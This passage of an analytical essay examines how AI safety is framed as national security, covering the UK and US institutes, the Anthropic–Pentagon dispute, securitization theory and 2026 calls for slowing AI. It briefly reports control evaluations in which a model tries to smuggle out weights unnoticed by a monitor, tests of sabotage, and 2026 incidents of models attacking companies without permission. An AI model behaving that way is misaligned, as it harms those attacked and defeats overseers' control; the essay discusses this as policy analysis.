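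The institute dropped bias but kept other social questions. The six subjects in UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, include "societal resilience" and "human influence" alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its staff have since studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI affects productivity at work, and why models tell users what they want to hear. If the institute had dropped bias because "security" covers only threats from an enemy, it would have dropped these questions too. Kyle's wish to stay out of arguments about speech better explains why it dropped bias and kept the others.

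The criminal misuse team was the main addition. To find out whether models help criminals, staff worked with other parts of government to write requests, such as one for ways to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded each request many times, put the versions to several models, and had another model grade every answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This method measures whether a model complies, but not whether a criminal would get more from the answer than from a search engine. The team planned to test that with human participants.

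Cyberattacks and biological weapons were already in the 2023 remit, so ministers were emphasizing existing work more than adding new work. By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability. It also had experts work alongside the models, because automated tests often failed to show the full extent of what a model could do.

### Whether alignment research survived

On the day of the renaming, the Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It thought the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring whether the plane was safe. An AI system that ran a power grid or a water supply could fail disastrously without an attacker.

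In what amounts to a reply, Kyle wrote to the Commons science committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. The letter only promised to address these risks, but the institute has since done so.

Its May 2025 agenda includes a team on autonomous systems, which studies whether models can escape control and whether they are inclined to try. The team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to do a legitimate job while smuggling out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without another model noticing. The trade association techUK (2025) listed alignment and control as one of the agenda's three priorities.

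The institute's publications show the same pattern. In 2024 its clearest post on the subject was a plan to study how developers could argue that a model would stay under control. Since the renaming it has published more than a dozen posts on misalignment, sabotage and methods of control. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods for testing alignment, and in the same month the institute reported on whether models would sabotage safety research. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects, with £27 million in total funding from the institute and its partners.

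A count of posts is a crude measure, because the institute published more about everything as it grew. It might have done still more on misalignment if it had kept its old name. But the critics predicted neglect on a scale that would be visible even in a crude count.

The security language in UK AISI's funding call seems to have excluded very little. *Our priority research areas* includes research on how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even if they try, and on how to design systems that do not try in the first place, which is the alignment problem.

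Outsiders cannot fully check the balance because the institute does not publish everything. Its agenda omits details of its work on dual-use science, which covers research that could help to make weapons, and the institute gives the sensitivity of its work as a reason for withholding some methods and aims. The institute also prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, so a fault that does a small injustice to millions of people will probably rank below a remote chance of a catastrophe.

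### The American remit

The Center for AI Policy's warning fits the American institute better. Before June 2025 the institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Commerce Department told the renamed centre, CAISI, to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks". The department also gave it tasks that have little to do with safety, including assessing the state of international AI competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

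The announcement does not mention misalignment. But many of the tests that CAISI might use to find backdoors in adversaries' systems could also reveal covert behaviour that nobody planted, in an American model as easily as a Chinese one. The remit gives CAISI a reason to develop such tests but no particular reason to run them on American models.

The word "demonstrable" may also have counted against including misalignment in 2025, when people could still dismiss it as speculation. The incidents of 2026 made that much harder. CAISI could reasonably study those incidents as cybersecurity risks, but the danger is that it would measure how much damage a model could do without asking why the model carried on.

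MacKenzie saw continuity, but Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". The joint work of the British and American institutes partly supports Carvao's view. In late 2024 the institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. But CAISI still tests American models under its agreements with developers, so it has added foreign models without dropping domestic ones.

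The American centre avoided the word "security" in its name but ended up with a narrower remit than the British institute, which adopted the word. Anyone who wants to protect alignment research should therefore care more about an organisation's assigned tasks than about its name.

### The charge that safety language speeds military adoption

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, fear a different distortion. Their worry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* is that the language of AI safety has helped to lower the standards for military AI. When Britain renamed its institute, the AI Now Institute (2025) took its partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. The argument has six steps:

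1. Engineers can call a system safe only for a particular use, and only against an agreed level of acceptable risk.
2. In a democracy, the public and its representatives should choose that level, and experts should measure the risk.
3. No legislature or international body has chosen such levels for AI.
4. AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap by giving looser meanings to established safety terms.
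5. They use an arms race with China, and speculative risks to human existence, to justify adopting AI quickly.
6. Military officials may therefore approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

Industry grades protective equipment, such as an emergency shut-off, by how often it may fail when needed. The strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. Calling a shut-off "safe" means little without saying which grade applies and where the equipment will operate.

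For the second step, Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should kill no more than about 100 people per million each year, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. He thought society should make this kind of judgement, and that a country which left it to technical experts was behaving like an autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he held this view during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

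Their example for the fourth step is the "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. AI companies have used the term for claims that a model will not undermine its developers' precautions or cause a large catastrophe, without giving a probability or saying what job the model will do. A military official who knows the older meaning could easily think an AI company's safety case provides more assurance than it does.

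This is a fair complaint. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and would not approve vehicles in general because one had done well on unrelated tests. A model's score on general tests is equally poor evidence that it can identify a military target.

The weak point is the step from loose language to military decisions. Establishing it would require a case in which officials relaxed a requirement because a developer's safety claims had reassured them. The paper describes Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated AI models and gave way to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". That suggests the Pentagon wanted speed, but not that anyone's safety case persuaded it. The paper also quotes Vice President JD Vance's view that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and argues that the looser meaning of safety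 made it easy to dismiss. Perhaps it did, but Vance's scorn for safety is hardly evidence that officials use it as cover.

The incidents of 2026 both weaken and support Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. They had treated claims about models acting autonomously against their developers' wishes as too speculative to test. Models have now attacked real companies without permission, so there is real behaviour to test for. But Anthropic admits that its own checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation is an ordinary engineering precaution, the kind Khlaaf and Myers West want developers to take seriously.

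When an AI company with a strong interest in safety sold to the military, its safety limits obstructed the military's plans, and the Pentagon tried to remove them. Of all the evidence, this is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for presenting AI safety as national security.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

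Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove the limits, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). When the company refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security. Federal agencies also banned its products, and Anthropic sued. A court later released emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. According to *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the emails showed that the dispute was about the limits, not access to the models.

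On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing before designating it a supply chain risk.

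Anthropic had also brought a separate, narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune's *Judge* (2026)). On 25 September that court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority found "ample support" for the supply-chain label (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Two courts had now reached opposite conclusions about the label within a month. By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the panel's 2–1 decision (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

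The Pentagon's position has some merit. A military cannot easily plan operations around a tool whose maker may forbid some of them, and elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how a country fights. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar point when they object to technologists choosing the public's level of acceptable risk. But Anthropic was declining to sell its own product for two purposes, not choosing that level for everyone, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. If Congress had written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

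The limits also show that the definitions of safety and security leave out some harms. A model that kills the wrong person because it misidentified a target has failed at safety. Neither definition covers the harm from mass surveillance, because the system would be working as its customer intended and nobody would be attacking it. A security agency is unlikely to pay for research on harms it might cause on purpose, so researchers who worry about those harms need another sponsor.

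### What a security customer can threaten

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but she blocked measures that went much further. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), these included telling military contractors that they could not do unrelated business with Anthropic.

A rule like that can cost a supplier far more than the contract in dispute. Suppose a supplier earns $200 million a year from the military and $2 billion from companies that also hold military contracts. If the military cancels its own order, the supplier loses $200 million. If the military also makes the other companies choose between the supplier and their military contracts, they may well drop the supplier, and the possible loss rises to $2.2 billion. An ordinary customer doesn't have this power. The education ministry, for example, could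 not tell every firm that sells it textbooks to stop using a particular software company.

The highway programme never faced a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, because civilian officials controlled both the designs and the money. Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon directly, and the Pentagon could present a disagreement over contract terms as a threat to national security. Courts often defer to the government on national security, which may help explain why the company won in one court and lost in the other.

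The case does not apply directly to safety research, because Anthropic was selling a tool for military operations and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the tool. A group that tests models for dangerous behaviour has no comparable product to restrict. The British institute has "security" in its name and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and it still published a detailed account of its failure to contain a test. However, it answers to a civilian science department, and a group that answered to a defence ministry might have found it harder to publish such an account.

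Researchers who depend on defence money are also financially weaker than Anthropic, which had other customers and could afford to fight for months in two courts. A small laboratory with one large defence grant could not, and a hint from its sponsor about next year's funding would probably be enough to make it comply, without a blacklist. Disputes like Anthropic's become public because the supplier refuses. If a laboratory quietly dropped a line of research to keep its grant, there would be no lawsuit and no emails for a court to release.

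## National security framing and agreement between states

The United States could build the Interstates without Soviet consent, but AI safety advocates may need agreement from other countries. If one country slows its AI companies and a rival doesn't, people everywhere still face the risks of what the rival's companies build. Presenting AI as a national security problem could make an agreement harder to reach.

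### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security*. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades others to treat it as one, whatever the size of the danger. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares terrorism with traffic accidents. Accidents kill many more people each year, but governments have fought wars and suspended civil rights over terrorism.

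Securitization starts when someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a threat could destroy something valuable, which is often the state but can also be an industry, a religious community or the climate. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would rule out, such as mass surveillance or war. If the audience doesn't accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

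By this standard, nobody securitized the highways. Eisenhower warned of atomic attack, but Congress still handled the roads as ordinary public works. A defence justification need not lead to exceptional measures. It becomes dangerous when the audience believes that the nation's survival is at stake and the normal rules no longer apply.

The theory is vague about who the audience is. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, criticises the founders for never explaining how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim, or which audience counts when there are several. It suggests looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement allows a government to act. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got the vote he needed from Parliament. For a domestic AI programme, the enabling audience is usually the legislature. For an agreement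 with China, it also includes the Chinese leadership, and a speech that names China as the threat is unlikely to persuade them.

### Sears on threats to humanity

*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) uses "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to rally people against threats to more than one state. Humanity has no parliament that could vote for emergency measures against such threats, and Buzan and Wæver acknowledged that their school had thought it hard to find an audience for these appeals.

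The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, on why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers of its own making. It is usually dated 2023, though Lecavalier (2023) reports that he defended it in October 2022. Sears argued that without a world government, the outcome depends on the great powers, whose leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger: that humanity is at risk and the powers must restrain themselves together, or that the nation is at risk and must become stronger than its rivals. When leaders fear the other country more than the danger itself, they compete and the danger remains.

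Sears considered ten cases and studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

| Sears's judgement | Attempts to protect humanity |
|---|---|
| At least partly successful | Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons; banning biological weapons; preventing nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause; repairing the ozone layer |
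| Failed | International control of atomic energy; banning nuclear weapons; global warming; the later "climate emergency"; loss of biodiversity; AI |

Atomic energy is his clearest example of failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. But the Americans already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave theirs up. Both governments then treated falling behind as the greater danger, and the arms race followed.

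Other scholars dispute the list. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears had overlooked the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, an agreement between great powers. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, whereas two of Sears's four successes concern nuclear weapons. With only ten cases and no agreement on which succeeded, any conclusion about why they succeeded is tentative.

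A more basic objection is that Sears's conclusion is partly true by definition. He defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone credible warns of a threat to humanity and states do too little to neutralize it, so saying that such failure leaves humanity exposed only repeats the definition. His causal claim is not true by definition, because states could in principle act effectively even if a national account of the danger prevailed. But it becomes circular if a researcher judges which account prevailed by whether states cooperated.

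Researchers could avoid this by giving speeches and internal memoranda from each case to readers who did not know how it ended, and asking them whether the speakers feared the rival or the shared danger more. They could then compare those ratings with what the states did. Even a strong match would not show that the framing caused the outcome, since two hostile governments will probably talk about national survival and refuse to cooperate for the same underlying reasons. Sears partly allowed for this, since he thought the outcome also depended on how stable the balance of power was, who had influence at home and what leaders believed.

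### Aschenbrenner's project and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a national security project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thought a country with superintelligence could defeat its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. China might catch up by stealing the weights of an American model at the critical moment, and he did not think private companies could prevent this. He therefore expected the US government to take charge through a secure national effort he called "the Project".

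Safety was part of his argument. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making sure its systems were under control, while a lead of only a month or two would force it to rush. He thought the alignment problem could be solved in the time available, and dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way".

A critic who drew on Sears replied that year that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. By Aschenbrenner's own estimates, superintelligence would cost so much that a government might have to pay for it. Governments will spend that much only if someone convinces them that national survival depends on it. The critic argued that without that persuasion, superintelligence might arrive much later and a pause would mean giving up much less.

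The critic also doubted that a government would use its lead for safety. Officials who justify an emergency programme by pointing to an enemy tend to keep believing the enemy is close behind. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and in the late 1950s it worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. Even if the government believed it was two years ahead of China, some adviser would surely argue that the lead was only two months.

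Aschenbrenner's position also has trouble accounting for China's response. If the Chinese government does not understand how powerful superintelligence would be, the United States has less need to hurry. If China does understand, and believes an American system would make its nuclear weapons useless, it has a reason to attack before the system is finished.

The reply also has a weakness, because it depends on how much influence the framing has. Companies were already racing for commercial reasons, as Leicht pointed out when he explained why no government had needed to take over. Private money has since paid for much of what the critic thought might need a government. A national security campaign did not start the race, though it could still make it faster or more secretive.

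Readers who sided with Aschenbrenner also objected that appeals to humanity have little political force. Security officials can influence politicians who would ignore such appeals, and an advocate who rejects the officials' help may end up with nothing. The critic answered that testing, technical standards and legal duties for developers can be adopted through ordinary politics, without declaring an emergency. This is a good answer for those measures, several of which already existed, but it is less convincing for an international halt to the most advanced AI, which would surely need extraordinary support.

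Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a further problem with appeals to humanity. Someone has to decide what humanity's interests are, and powerful states might present their own as everyone's. They call this "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also doubt that governments can protect the whole planet using habits learned from protecting borders. For AI, the countries with the most advanced systems might write a global agreement that kept everyone else behind and call it a safety measure. A rival might then see an appeal to humanity much as it would see an appeal to American security.

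### What counts as the threat

The debate tends to combine a government's choice of whom to protect, the nation or humanity, with its choice of what to protect them from, a rival state or the AI systems themselves. The second choice seems to matter more for agreement between states. A Chinese official who cares only about China has as much reason as an American to fear a system that nobody can control.

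A simple model shows why. Two countries each choose whether to race or slow down, and each scores the outcomes from 0 to 4. The first column lists their scores if each worries only about the other. The second lists their scores if each also believes that an AI system built in a hurry could escape control and harm people at home, which makes winning the race alone less attractive.

| Outcome for one country | Fears only its rival | Also fears losing control of AI |
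|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A country that fears only its rival does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

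With the second set of scores, a country does better by slowing down if its rival does too. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. The countries still care only about themselves, but they could keep an agreement if each had enough evidence that the other was keeping it. The scores are invented, and a government that thought loss of control unlikely would put the value of winning closer to 4. Still, the model gives some reason to think that advocates could appeal to national interest without ruling out cooperation, as long as they present loss of control as the danger.

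American writing about AI gives some evidence that the choice of danger matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the news media. They labelled passages by subject and counted how often two labels occurred together:

| | With "regulation" | With "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
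| "Adversary" | 1 | 18 |
| "Catastrophic" | 19 | 0 |

The writers almost never discussed regulation when they discussed adversaries, and never discussed military uses when they discussed catastrophe. The technical organizations mostly wrote about dangers to humanity. The government texts varied with the department that issued them, which suggests that an agency's job influences which danger it sees. This also limits the evidence, because a defence department will write about adversaries and armies whatever it thinks of regulation. The sample is also small, at 25 texts.

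Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as a risk to manage through ordinary policy, without naming an enemy or using emergency powers. They think this would make cooperation easier to sustain. Their evidence cannot show that it would, because it consists of word counts of what people wrote and does not cover agreements between states.

Politicians can also use national security to argue against cooperation. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon, and cautioned European governments against "partnering with such regimes", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A safety advocate who had helped persuade an audience that AI was mainly a contest with China would struggle to answer that warning.

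### Restraint out of self-interest

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivalry between states could itself produce restraint. They assume that states look after their own strength because no higher authority will protect them. AI could transform economic and military power, so a state that saw its rival about to dominate would have strong reason to intervene. It could sabotage the rival's project with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If every government expects this, none should think it worthwhile to try for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

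Unlike an appeal to humanity, the proposal does not require governments to trust one another or care about foreigners. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone can detect. Under this proposal, a state would have to strike first, based on its guess about how close a rival's research was to success. A breakthrough might come from better software, which would not change how a data centre looked from outside. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over a project years from completion, or notice a successful one too late.

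*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes much the same danger but uses it to argue against racing at all. A state that is behind may see its rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking, particularly if no treaty commits the winner to leaving it alone. The leader may also lose its lead, because spies could steal the model. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the paper argues for restraint on the basis of US national interests, but it relies on agreement where they rely on the threat of sabotage.

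Deterrence also does little about loss of control, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls a less familiar risk of an arms race. Sabotage might stop a rival from dominating the world, but it would not make anyone's systems safer. A government that feared sabotage might also hide its best research, which would give outside safety researchers less chance to find faults.

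### The example of arms control

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that governments can see each other as enemies and still agree to limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Belfield said was missing from Sears's list, restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Both governments signed it for their own security, while each was aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at the other.

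Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each have 1,000 missiles, and one side builds interceptors that can stop 500. The other, fearing that it can no longer retaliate, builds 500 more missiles. Both have now spent heavily, and 1,000 missiles would still get through. If neither builds interceptors, both can save the money and worry less about a surprise attack. An American general could have accepted this argument against interceptors without any concern for Soviet lives.

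National security framing does not always defeat cooperation, and Sears's conclusion is too strong if it means that it does. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. They could also check compliance with the 1972 treaty by satellite, because missile defences needed large radars and launch sites. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI. A spy satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the computers inside are training.

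AI competition may also have a clearer end point than a nuclear arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. Two countries can both have enough missiles to deter each other, but only one can get a patent first. If governments think superintelligence is like a patent, they will be most tempted to break an agreement when they are closest to success, which is when the agreement matters most.

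No country yet has superintelligence to give up. Aschenbrenner's critic thought this might make agreement easier than it was in 1946, when the Soviet Union was negotiating with the United States, which already had the atomic bomb. That advantage will disappear if one side builds superintelligence first.

### The events of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow this work down. The published version listed 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

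Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which helps to explain how so many senior people at competing companies could sign.

The statement names no enemy. It describes uncontrolled AI as the danger, and competition between companies and countries as the reason nobody will slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same terms. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, called an American-backed effort vital both for the liberties of the free world and for everyone's prosperity.

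The letter shows that people can ask a national government for help without presenting another nation as the threat. OpenAI, which has a strong interest in racing, endorsed the letter's aim and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only a week earlier, which makes it hard to attribute its response to the letter's wording.

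OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later suggested on a podcast that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. The incident seems to have influenced him more than any framing of the issue.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the last step should go only as far as possible and that governments should take seriously how hard it is to check compliance. He also wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead.

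Amodei used both framings. Willison records that a few days before the July letter appeared with his signature, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. He also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which train models on the outputs of stronger ones. The two positions are consistent, since someone can fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead. But a Chinese official could easily see them as a plan to slow China down first and talk about safety later.

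The US government then made a similar accusation on 8 September, when three security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had carried out industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Within a week of the accusation, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

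China's reaction is roughly what Sears would have predicted, but that is weak evidence that the security framing caused it. China had reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the companies that were ahead, however they described it. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely in any case. The July talks also show that the two governments could discuss AI while treating each other as rivals, although an argument about copying is very different from an agreement on safety.

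The accusation may help the case for slowing down. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If that is correct, Chinese companies depend on American progress, and a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. The United States would then risk less by going first than its security officials tend to assume. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, the risk would be greater. American officials could try to find out which account is right before deciding that they cannot slow down without China's agreement.
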